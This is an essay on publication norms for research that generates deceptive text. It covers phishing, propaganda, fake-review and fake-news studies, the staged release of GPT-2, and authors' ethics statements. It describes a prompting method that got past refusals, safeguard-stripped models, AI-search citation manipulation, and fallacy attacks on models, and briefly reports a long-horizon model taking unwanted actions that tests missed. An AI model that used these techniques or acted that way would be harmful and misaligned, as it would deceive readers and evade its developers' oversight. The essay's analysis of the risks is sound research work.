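# Publication norms for research on generating deceptive text

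## What is deceptive-text research, and what does publishing it release?

Deceptive text is writing intended to make readers believe something false about the facts, who wrote it, or what it is for. Examples include fake news articles, phishing emails (messages that trick people into clicking a link or handing over a password) and invented product reviews. Some researchers produce such text, usually to find out how well it works or how to stop it. Large language models, AI systems that write in response to instructions called prompts, let them produce it cheaply and in bulk.

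Publishing an account of how to write a phishing email that gets past a spam filter helps both the people who run the filter and the people who want to beat it. Scientific fields usually handle this problem through publication norms, which are shared expectations about what researchers publish, withhold or delay, and why. In deceptive-text research these norms are loose, and researchers with similar material release very different things.

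### What the researchers do

Phishing studies measure whether people fall for deceptive emails. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 people at a university as part of its mandatory security training. Their software searched the web for each email address, then used language models to condense the results into a profile of the person and write an email based on it. Of the people who received these tailored emails, 10.0% clicked the link, compared with 3.9% for generic phishing. Emails tailored by hand had a much higher click rate, 24.2%, but the automated ones cost about three cents each.

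Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, found a far higher click rate of 54% for fully automated emails. Emails by human experts had the same rate, compared with 12% in the control group. However, the study had only 101 participants across four groups, and the staff in Czybik and colleagues’ study knew that a phishing exercise was coming. Both studies found an effect in the same direction, but together they provide little evidence of its size.

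Propaganda researchers tend to study what models will write. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) took thesis statements from 1,000 news articles and asked three models to argue for them in the style of propaganda. A classifier they had trained to detect propaganda flagged 99% of the articles from OpenAI's GPT-4o, 99% from Mistral Small 3 and 77% from Meta's Llama 3.1. Telling GPT-4o beforehand not to produce propaganda made no difference, but further training with the best of three methods reduced Llama's share to 10%.

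Researchers usually test fake reviews by asking whether people can spot them. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) studied how real Amazon customers write, including their typing errors, and turned the patterns into prompts. They then asked 300 British adults to tell real reviews from generated ones in a set of 50. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

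Persuasion experiments also change what people believe. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans for *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a model arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and a correction straight afterwards more than reversed the increase. In a later experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate claims and belief still rose by 4.6 points, so text can be deceptive without containing a false sentence.

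Finally, some researchers build collections of false text that others can use to train or test detectors. In *Many Ways to Be Fake*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026) started with 4,000 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. They had a model write news stories based on these claims, then had models revise the drafts to make them more convincing. Some stories were wholly invented, and others mixed real facts with distortions. The resulting dataset, MANYFAKE, contains 6,798 fake articles. Detectors did well on the wholly invented stories and badly on the mixed ones.

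### What a paper can release

A paper always releases a finding and, to count as science, must give some account of its method. Authors may also release prompts, data, code or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

| Released item | Example | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Tailored phishing gets 10.0% clicks, generic phishing 3.9% | Security managers deciding what to protect; fraudsters deciding whether tailoring pays. Both still have to build everything |
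| Method | The search, profile and email steps of Czybik and colleagues | Researchers who want to check the study; deceivers who can program |
| Prompts | The review-writing instructions of Meng and colleagues | Anybody with a chatbot |
| Generated text | The articles of Wang and colleagues; the conversations of Costello and colleagues | Detector builders, who need many examples; deceivers, who can repost it or train a model on it |
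| Code | A program that takes in an email address and puts out a phishing email | Anybody able to run it, for replication or for fraud |
| Model weights | A model with its safeguards trained away | Anybody with suitable hardware, who can then run and alter the model beyond its developer's control |

The rows are not quite in order from harmless to dangerous. Prompts take less skill to use than a description of a method, and sometimes less than code. How dangerous a dataset is also depends a good deal on what its text is paired with. To train Llama away from propaganda, Jose and colleagues matched each propagandistic article with a neutral one on the same thesis and marked the neutral one as preferred. Swapping the marks would produce a dataset for training a model towards propaganda. Jose and colleagues offer this dataset on request and print their prompts in full.

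A paper's methods can also include techniques that are useful for deception. Wang and colleagues found that models often refused a direct request for fake news, so they developed a two-step way of asking that met far fewer refusals. They needed it to build a test for detectors, but it would work just as well for building a fake news site, and the paper includes both the method and the prompts.

Even advice to defenders can help forgers. Meng and colleagues point out that a forger could use earlier guidelines for recognising fake reviews as a list of habits to avoid.

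### Three definitions of dual use

The common name for work that can serve both sides is "dual use", but people who use the term do not all mean the same thing by it. MANYFAKE makes a good test case, because behind the dataset stands a generator that its makers built on purpose to produce fake news, in order to study it. (The Allen Institute for AI had done something similar in 2019 with its Grover model.)

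The oldest sense of "dual-use" comes from arms control. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, the EU's export regulation defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military purposes, including software and technology. The regulation works mainly through a list of items, under headings such as nuclear materials, electronics, lasers and avionics. A researcher who sends a listed item abroad electronically counts as an exporter.

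An army could use a fake-news generator in an influence operation, an organised and usually covert effort to shift public opinion or behaviour. The definition's general wording might therefore cover the generator, although none of the listed headings obviously does. The definition hardly addresses swindlers or dishonest marketers, who are civilians harming other civilians. Member states may still restrict unlisted items for reasons of public security.

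Hovy and Spruit (2016), in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, brought the term to researchers who work on the computer processing of language. They defined it very broadly, to cover experiments that, with no harm intended, "can still have unintended consequences that negatively affect people's lives". Van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, adopted this broad definition for a survey of researchers who build text-generating systems. The 23 respondents named disinformation and phishing, but also the energy use of data centres, lost creative jobs and the neglect of minority languages. One thought the question ridiculous and suggested asking it about matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink.

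This definition covers the abuse of a fake-news generator, since Wang and colleagues intended none. But it doesn't distinguish accidental harm from harm caused by an adversary. A data centre uses the same amount of electricity whoever reads the paper, whereas a fraud may depend on who reads it. "Unintended" is also an odd word for a harm that the authors foresaw, wrote down and decided to risk.

Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, object that Hovy and Spruit leave out malicious reuse altogether. That reading seems too strict, because in the same passage Hovy and Spruit warn about other people appropriating the technology for their own purposes, noting for example that techniques for detecting fake reviews can also generate them. But Kaffee and colleagues do focus on the adversary. Drawing on a survey of the field, they define dual use as the malicious reuse of artefacts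 developed without harmful intent. They exclude unintended harms, such as gender bias in machine translation, and tasks whose primary use they consider harmful, such as predicting reoffending rates.

Whether the second exclusion applies to the fake-news generator depends on what "primary use" means. The definition covers the generator if the term means the use its builders intended, which was testing detectors, but excludes it if the term means what the program does, which is make fake news. The second reading would also exclude the phishing program of Czybik and colleagues, who see few benign applications for it. The definition would then leave out the artefacts that authors have most reason to hesitate to release.

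A smaller oddity is that Kaffee and colleagues count only "violence" as harm and exclude "sanction", their term for violence that those in power regard as justified. Taken literally, that could exempt a state's own propaganda campaign, which is surely one of the cases people worry about most.

The core of Kaffee and colleagues' definition of dual use is useful for decisions about publishing if we drop its exclusion for harmful tasks. Dual use then means the possibility that someone will deliberately use work that others did for a good purpose to cause harm. Whether the term applies depends on the purpose of the work, not on what the artefact does, which affects how bad the reuse would be.

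### Information hazards and marginal contribution

The philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed the same problem in terms of knowledge rather than tools. In *Information Hazards* (2011), he defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Accurate knowledge of how to produce thousands of fake articles that mislead voters fits this definition, but the articles themselves do not because they are false.

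Bostrom's categories fit the list of artefacts fairly well. Prompts, code and weights are data hazards, because their specific details create the risk. A bare finding can be an idea hazard, because sometimes a capable person needs only to know that something is possible. Bostrom's attention hazard is easier to miss. Somebody who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and a paper that singles out an effective one saves them the search, even if every fact in it was already public.

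Authors often counter that a paper's marginal contribution is small, meaning that publishing it adds little to what people could already do. They usually make this argument in the ethics statement, where they discuss the paper's possible harms and justify their choices. Jose and colleagues concede that their study could inform malicious actors about what the models can do. But they write that the experiment was trivial to carry out, so the study "may only be marginally helpful to such actors". This is persuasive for the prompts, since a propagandist could come up with something similar in a minute. The argument is weaker for a dataset of matched articles, which takes real work to assemble, and it does not address the attention hazard.

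A publication's marginal contribution also depends on what is already available. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that had been further trained to remove nearly all safeguards. It promoted the conspiracy theory in 97% of the relevant conversations. Ordinary GPT-4o did the same in the second experiment and raised belief nearly as much (11.9 points). Publishing a method for removing that model's safeguards would therefore have given a propagandist almost no additional help.

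The researchers later tested GPT-5.2, which complied only 21% of the time and on average reduced people's belief in the theory. A method for unlocking it should be compared with the best alternative already available to a propagandist. By that measure it would add little, because three rival models in the same experiment complied in 88% to 97% of cases.

Czybik and colleagues call their phishing workflow straightforward to implement and warn that criminals could carry out such attacks with limited preparation. Yet they write in their ethics statement that withholding the code ensures that similar attacks take "notable effort". Both claims may be true of different criminals, such as a competent programmer and an amateur, but the more criminals the warning applies to, the less protection withholding the code can provide.

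Authors have to decide what to release, to whom and when, and can decide differently for each part of their work. Czybik and colleagues published their finding, method and prompts, and kept the participants' personal data private. They put the code in a restricted record on the repository Zenodo, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2025). Official security institutions and academic collaborators on related research can apply for access, subject to an ethical review and a confidentiality agreement. The team deposited the code in December 2025 and, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of them work, planned to present the paper in August 2026. The record has no end date for the restriction, although the code will presumably become less useful to criminals each year, as models improve and other people write the same program.

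## What happened when the first text generators were held back?

The first prominent decision to withhold a text generator came in February 2019, when the AI company OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could write several fairly coherent paragraphs in a matching style, although a good sample usually took a few tries. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described the model and its results, but OpenAI withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing. Journalists and other researchers soon described GPT-2 as "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in the announcement.

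OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped the restriction would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

### GPT-2's release in stages

There was no schedule at the start. In February OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted staged release, in which a developer publishes weaker versions first and stronger ones later, in May. The versions differed in their number of parameters, another name for a model's weights. (OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

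| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the experience so far and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

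Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that between the stages, OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation, tested detectors and checked the models for bias. Four outside institutions also studied GPT-2. Cornell University looked at whether readers believed the text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies at how extremists might use it, the University of Texas at Austin at how well software could detect it, and the University of Oregon at its biases. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, a partner reported every four weeks and submitted any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds.

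The Cornell research measured how credible readers found GPT-2's articles. In August OpenAI had reported that 72% of one group of readers found them credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist might. For the November release, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested stories without this human selection. A program cleaned up 300 stories from each of the three larger models, and 200 people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

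OpenAI wrote that this small increase made it more inclined to release the full model. A weakness in this reasoning is that OpenAI was comparing the full model with one it had itself published in August, which had already brought most of the gain in credibility. If a developer compares each version only with the one before, every release can look minor, even if the combined increase is large. The survey was also narrow, because all the stories were generated from the same opening sentence about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship.

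The Middlebury team tested misuse more directly. They collected texts from four ideologies (white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism) and trained a copy of GPT-2 further, or fine-tuned it, on each. They then had each copy complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. The results used the vocabulary of their sources and mostly took the same positions, with exceptions such as a passage from the white supremacist copy calling for the destruction of Christianity. Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for an existing detector to recognise. The team had not yet tested whether anybody found the text convincing, but the findings were surely a reason for caution, and OpenAI did not explain how it had weighed them. Perhaps they mattered less by November because extremists could already fine-tune the 774-million-parameter model.

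OpenAI's new detector recognised text from the full model with about 95% accuracy. The company did not consider this good enough for use on its own, and in August it had said that detection would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of the 10,000 articles on a platform, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine text. It would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written articles but also flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong.

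By the end of the delay, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had built tools to do so. GPT-2 was also no longer the largest model that anyone could download, but OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a complete test case of a staged release. At least the last weeks of the delay seem to have been more about setting an example than preventing fake news.

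### Nine months without observed misuse

The lack of observed abuse while OpenAI withheld the full model doesn't show whether the delay was necessary. Supporters could say that the delay kept a dangerous model from people who would have abused it, and critics could say that the model was harmless. We should expect to see no abuse in either case.

The smaller models are a somewhat better test, because anyone could use them. OpenAI found no misuse of those either, which suggests that demand among spammers was low. But this finding applies to the full model only if usefulness for deception grows gradually with size. OpenAI thought that misuse would become more likely once the output was more reliable and coherent, so there could have been a threshold that the smaller models did not reach.

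From late August, other people's replications, about the same size as the full GPT-2, were public, and by early November OpenAI's monitoring had still found no evidence of misuse. This slightly favours the critics, but it covers only about ten weeks, and Solaiman and colleagues expected malicious groups to be slow to build such tools into their operations.

All of this depends on what OpenAI could observe. Its staff could read public forums, where the people who discussed misusing GPT-2 showed little technical understanding. They could not observe state-backed groups or sophisticated criminals, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge. Those groups could also have trained their own model, so the delay would have done little to stop them. Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills, but the ones they could observe did not seem able to do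 much with the model anyway. The delay therefore probably prevented little, but the evidence for this is weak, and OpenAI could not have known it in February.

The delay was also meant to give others time to prepare, and some groups did. One built a tool that highlights suspiciously predictable words, which raised untrained readers' success at spotting machine-written text from 54% to 72%. It is unclear how much of this work needed the delay, because the announcement alone might have prompted it, and researchers could work with the smaller models and with the sample texts that OpenAI published in May.

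### Grover and CTRL

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, thought that keeping generators private would make people less safe. Their paper, *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, describes Grover, a generator whose largest version was the same size as GPT-2. They trained it on 120 gigabytes of news articles, each split into its website, date, authors, headline and body, so that it learned to produce any of these parts from the others. A user could enter a false headline and the name of a newspaper, get an article in that paper's style, and then have Grover make up the author. Crowd workers gave propaganda written by humans an average trustworthiness score of 2.19 out of 3, and 2.42 after Grover rewrote it.

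The team's main argument for release was that Grover was also a good detector. After training on 5,000 of its own articles, it could tell Grover's articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, while the best of the other detectors managed 73%. (OpenAI later found that a different type of model detected GPT-2's text better than GPT-2 did.)

In "Why We Released Grover" (2019), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, Rowan Zellers gave three reasons for releasing the model. He argued that the danger was limited for now, because Grover's long articles were easy to detect and a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to keep it on message. He also thought the model was easy to replicate. The largest version cost only $35,000 to make, about $10,000 for collecting the data and $25,000 for training, so a serious adversary would probably train something bigger. Finally, he argued that researchers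 need the actual weights to study defences. Zellers considered letting researchers query a model without seeing its weights as a compromise, but he expected this would either fail to prevent misuse or hamper the research.

These reasons are in tension. Grover is supposed to be too weak to do much damage, yet also the most effective model of the threat that researchers could get. Both can be true if a mediocre generator helps defenders more than it helps deceivers, but that claim needs evidence, and the training cost doesn't provide it.

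In practice the team was more cautious than the essay's argument required. It published the code and the smaller models at once, but gave the largest model only to researchers who applied, and more than 30 teams received it. Zellers was unhappy with this arrangement because checking every applicant took a lot of time and his team had made up the rules by itself. He wanted the research community to agree on shared rules, perhaps with peer reviewers voting on whether to release a model. On 17 September 2019 the team let anyone download the largest model. Several months had passed and other groups had published large models, so the team now saw little harm in releasing it. People who wanted the news dataset still had to apply.

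In September 2019, Salesforce, a business software company, released every trained version of *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) at once rather than in stages. With 1.63 billion parameters, it was the largest public language model at the time. Users could steer the style and content of its text with labels called control codes. For example, they could request a product review with a particular star rating, or enter an invented web address to get an article that suited the site and date.

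Keskar and colleagues said that science should be open and replicable, and that voluntary moratoriums had a poor record of controlling technologies with harmful uses, so they preferred other precautions. Before they released CTRL, experts at the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and other organisations, reviewed the plan. The team also worked through scenarios of future misuse. They published the model with a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force, and an email address where users could explain what they were doing with it.

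The outside review was an improvement on a team deciding alone, although Keskar and colleagues do not report what the experts advised. The measures after release depend on users' goodwill, and a fraudster is unlikely to write in. Releasing CTRL was also in tension with the case for Grover. Zellers had counted the lack of control over existing generators among the reasons they could do little damage, and CTRL offered that control.

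### Replication by students

Critics of OpenAI's decision often said that withholding GPT-2 was pointless because others could rebuild it. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, set out to prove this. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues report that they trained a full-size model in 2019 with no previous experience in language modelling, at an estimated cost of $50,000 in cloud computing. It performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tested. They released the weights in August, arguing that many other people could also replicate GPT-2 and that large models were the best available tool against generated text.

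The two students' demonstration is impressive, but they adapted code that the Grover team had published and used computing power that Google provided. A spammer could have downloaded the same code but would have had to pay for the computers. Replication was easy partly because other researchers had been open, and each release made the next one easier. The students also reconstructed the dataset that OpenAI had withheld. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading their version almost 500,000 times a month.

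Another student, Connor Leahy, was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich when he announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his own full-sized version of GPT-2 on 1 July 2019 unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He kept it private after talking to OpenAI and other researchers, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

OpenAI replied to the replication argument that it had never expected to withhold the model permanently. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet published a full-sized version. This is a fair point, since swindlers can't use an unpublished model. But OpenGPT-2 appeared before the end of the month, so for anyone willing to use a substitute, the delay lasted about six months rather than nine.

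### Publicity and open science

Many machine-learning researchers suspected that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 to get attention. According to CSET, people working on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision, even if they did not think GPT-2 especially risky. Zellers noted that OpenAI showed journalists the most capable model but at first gave researchers working on defences a weaker one, which did not help its case. EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group) left open whether withholding the model was right, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

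OpenAI's motives are hard to establish from outside, and a sincere worry can also attract publicity. Some people who knew the field were surprised by GPT-2. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching through the output of an earlier system in 2016 for a single plausible sentence, and being "pretty shocked" by what GPT-2 wrote. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, defended holding the model back by saying that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was of little use for a model so easy to replicate, but might be valuable as a precedent.

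Clark's defence is reasonable, but it differs from the reason OpenAI had given for holding the model back, which was the danger of misuse. A rehearsal can be worthwhile even if the model is harmless. If the rehearsal was the main benefit, EFF's complaint has some force, because the public heard mostly about the danger.

Advocates of open science objected that outsiders could not check OpenAI's results or build on them. Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, supported withholding the model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that researchers must consider how people will misuse what they release.

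OpenAI shared the larger models with partners and published about 250,000 sample texts for each model and setting. The samples were enough to train a detector, but not to study what happens when somebody alters the model. The Middlebury team could study that only as a partner. OpenAI chose the partners, and each partnership took extensive negotiation. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later suggested that a neutral board should decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access if they published something unflattering.

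### From published weights to interfaces

From June 2020, OpenAI gave developers and researchers access to its next model, GPT-3, through an interface instead of publishing the weights. Users send in a prompt, the model runs on the company's computers, and only the text comes back. This is close to the compromise that Zellers had rejected. Its major advantage is that the company can revise its decision after release. It can see how people use the model, add safeguards and cut off individual users, none of which was possible once people had downloaded GPT-2.

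The company also learns how people misuse the model. OpenAI later wrote that abuse through the interface often took "different forms than we feared most". Outside researchers, however, can't inspect or freely alter the model. A prompt published in a study of deceptive text may stop working when the company updates its model, which limits the harm but also makes the study harder to repeat.

An interface controls access to a model only while the weights stay secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose developer offered hosted access first and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Computing also became much cheaper. By 2024, a program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024).

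OpenAI has since come to see its caution in 2019 as excessive. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution" from a time when it expected AI to advance in one sudden leap. OpenAI now favours what it calls iterative deployment, releasing systems step by step and learning from their use. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later left the company, objected to this account in March 2025. He said the launch was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one (Fortune, 2025). His description fits the months from May onwards, but the February announcement contained no plan for further steps. OpenAI was also reconsidering its policy on weights. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a public question-and-answer session that he thought the company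 had been "on the wrong side of history" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

In the best-known cases of 2026, developers held models back for reasons other than deceptive text. In April Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview to a small group because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nolan (2026) reported that the aim was to give defenders time to strengthen their systems. OpenAI had made the same argument for delay earlier, but with weaker evidence. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* cites thousands of vulnerabilities that Anthropic's model had found in operating systems and browsers. Defenders also had a clearer task than they would with deceptive text, since they can repair a flaw in a browser but not a reader's willingness to believe a news story.

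The restriction lasted two months. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic opened a model of this class to everyone on 9 June. *Behold Mythos!* describes the public version, Claude Fable 5, as having unusually strict limits on what users could do. The charge of publicity seeking also returned. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus observed that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the warnings and that the model stopped being too dangerous once the company had "tacked some guardrails on". The safeguards are a real difference from 2019, however. Anthropic released a restricted product through an interface, whereas in November 2019 OpenAI published the same GPT-2 model it had withheld in February.

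Developers now also hold models back because of what the models themselves might do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused staff access to a model built for long-running tasks after it took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and closer monitoring. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that staff at both companies feared some of their unreleased models were too unsafe to release at all.

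## What reasons do authors give for publishing?

Most researchers who study deceptive text have to decide what to do with a prompt, a dataset or a program, rather than whether to release a model like GPT-2. They usually explain the decision in an ethics statement, sometimes only a few sentences long. Eight statements from 2025 and 2026, in papers on propaganda, misinformation, fallacies and phishing, contain six main reasons. These papers are not a representative sample, so they illustrate the kinds of reasons authors give but not how common each kind is.

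Every one of the reasons depends on a premise that authors seldom spell out.

| Reason | Hidden premise | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers already know this | The people who might misuse the paper are the ones who already have the knowledge | Sales, forum posts or attacks from before publication that use the same technique |
| The paper adds little | What was easy for the researchers is easy for deceivers | A trial in which novices do as well without the paper as with it |
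| Defenders need it | Defenders will use the material and could not get it privately | Better results against real deception by defenders who used it |
| People should be aware of the danger | Somebody who did not know will find out and act | A rule, product or habit that changed because of the paper |
| We have left out the harmful parts | The missing parts are hard to replace | Outsiders who try to rebuild them from the paper and fail |
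| The release is only for research | Would-be misusers obey the label, or somebody enforces it | Cases of enforcement, or of people whom the label put off |

None of the eight teams estimates how much misuse to expect or cites a case of someone misusing a similar earlier paper. Judging whether the premises hold across the field requires outside evidence, but a paper's own results often show how plausible they are in its case.

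### The study of AI-search manipulation

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, by Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), contains the fullest of the eight statements. They studied AI-search services such as Perplexity and ChatGPT Search, which look up web pages and write answers that cite them. They wanted to know whether an ordinary person could get invented material into those answers by posting it on the right website.

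They first collected 17,211 citations from ten services and found that the services rely heavily on a few websites. In the most extreme case, 20 websites received 70.8% of the citations. They then examined 22 publishing platforms behind frequently cited sites and found that a newcomer could open an account and post fairly easily on 15 of them. Finally, they posted articles about an invented concept, and eight of the ten services cited them within a week. In matched comparisons, one article on a favoured platform had more effect than 20 posts elsewhere, and 40 posts on a self-hosted website received no citations within a week.

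Liu and colleagues admit that a manipulator could reuse their way of finding valuable targets. They give three reasons for publishing anyway. The first is that "the threat is already commercialized", since some companies sell visibility in AI answers. The team surveyed what these companies advertise and bought one package for $14. Within 28 minutes the vendor had put 13 posts about an invented research topic on five platforms, and within an hour one AI-search service had cited one of them.

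This is decent evidence that the technique is for sale. The vendor also seems to have known where to post, since the team had identified four of the five platforms through its own measurements. But it was a single purchase, as the authors point out, and the topic was harmless. We can't tell from it whether the vendor would have posted false medical advice, how many would-be manipulators know that such vendors exist, or whether vendors know how much better one well-placed article is than 20 badly placed ones. Earlier research had left that last question open, according to the paper's introduction. Vendors may have worked out the answer by trial and error.

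The authors also argue that the figures help defenders more than manipulators, because defenders need them to set priorities while manipulators "can already purchase or observe operational know-how". The claim about manipulators repeats the commercial argument and rests on the same thin evidence. To its credit, the team sent all ten AI-search services a report that included the most effective posting strategies, and six replied that they would take the findings into account. The companies best placed to fix the problem therefore did not need the public paper, which weakens the claim about defenders.

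Liu and colleagues also argue that without their measurements, researchers, platform developers and policymakers could not judge how serious the problem is. This is probably their best reason, because most of these people received no private report. It supports publishing the size of the effect more than it supports naming the nine platforms where the team posted. Policymakers don't need the names, although researchers would need them to check the result.

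The team is withholding its templates for generating articles and any other tools that would directly make misuse easier. It may release aggregate data after a review. The templates are probably the easiest part to replace, because a language model can draft an article about almost anything (the team drafted its own with AI help). Software that queries ten services and extracts their citations would take more work to rebuild. But a manipulator would presumably benefit most from knowing how much the choice of platform matters, which is the paper's main finding.

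### Work that was easy to do

Liu and colleagues claim that manipulators already have the knowledge. Jose and colleagues make the more modest claim that manipulators could easily get it, and call their own propaganda experiment trivial. Three of the models they tried wrote the propaganda, and four refused (GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). A propagandist could learn from the paper which models to avoid, but could also find out in a few minutes by trying them.

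The hard part of the study was measuring the results. Three experts annotated 500 news articles to help train the detector, and three experts later checked 200 of the generated articles by hand. This work mostly benefits people who want to study or detect propaganda. The argument from triviality is strongest when, as here, a deceiver would want the easy part of the work and a defender would want the hard part. Relying on it would be much riskier for a technique that took the researchers an afternoon only because they were good programmers.

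*Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) offers a narrower version of the argument. Its system helps fact-checkers find texts that push a particular narrative, such as that carbon dioxide is good for us because it feeds plants. A language model writes ten short made-up examples of the narrative, and the system looks for real texts that resemble them. This method scored 0.494 out of 1 on the main dataset, compared with 0.299 for a search using only a description of the narrative.

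The authors worry that their method could encourage others to train models to write better disinformation, but they point out that they used only models that anyone can already download. This is a good answer as far as model weights go, because the study released no new model. It doesn't cover the method, for which the team has published code, or the finding that an ordinary version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote all 170 requested texts without refusing. Neither the method nor the finding seems very dangerous, because the texts were short and the team needed them only as search queries.

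Upravitelev and colleagues leave open whether anyone should publish models trained to write disinformation and, if so, how to control the release. The other teams mostly write as if these questions were settled.

### What defenders get

In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that publishing helps defenders, calling the public release of their data "essential". The data are 19,492 misleading arguments meant to talk a language model out of a correct answer. One is that silicon must be the most abundant element in the Earth's crust because sand is mostly silicon dioxide. Each argument uses one of ten logical fallacies. The team tested six models by presenting up to three arguments in a row.

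The results could help developers see where a model needs work, but they could also help attackers choose which fallacy to try. The largest Llama 3.1 model avoided the wrong answer in only 29% of cases when the arguments played on the double meaning of a word, but in 93% when they were circular. Shen and colleagues found a partial remedy. When they told GPT-4 to reason step by step, it became 7 to 13 points more resistant to most of the fallacies, though slightly less resistant to appeals to authority. The models studied are now old, which limits how useful the figures are for either defense or attack.

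A better argument for releasing this dataset than the general one about defence is that sharing it helps developers more than attackers. Developers can compare the resistance of their models only if they all test with the same arguments, so a shared collection is more useful to them than a private one. Attackers don't need comparability and can have a model write a new fallacy on any subject. Shen and colleagues come close to this point when they describe the collection as standardised, but they do not explain why that favours defenders. To confirm it, we would want to see developers use the collection to make a model more robust.

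Shen and colleagues also appeal to responsible disclosure, which in computer security usually means telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. They do not mention contacting any developer, and seem to mean only that giving researchers tools for finding weaknesses is a step towards fixing them.

Poliakov and Shvai (2025), in *MisSynth*, have much better evidence of a benefit to defenders, but they leave it out of their ethics section. They used GPT-5 to write 901 fallacious arguments that misrepresent real scientific articles on health, and trained several models to identify the fallacies. A small Llama 3.1 model improved from 0.334 to 0.711 on a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, passing GPT-4, which had scored 0.649 without such training. In a separate check with another model, they replaced the arguments with meaningless filler text and the benefit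 disappeared, so it had come from the deceptive content itself.

In their three-sentence ethics section, they explain that a language model generated the data, note that no medical expert reviewed them, and warn that malicious actors could use them to spread health misinformation more effectively. They give no reason for publishing the data, although the code and dataset are both on GitHub.

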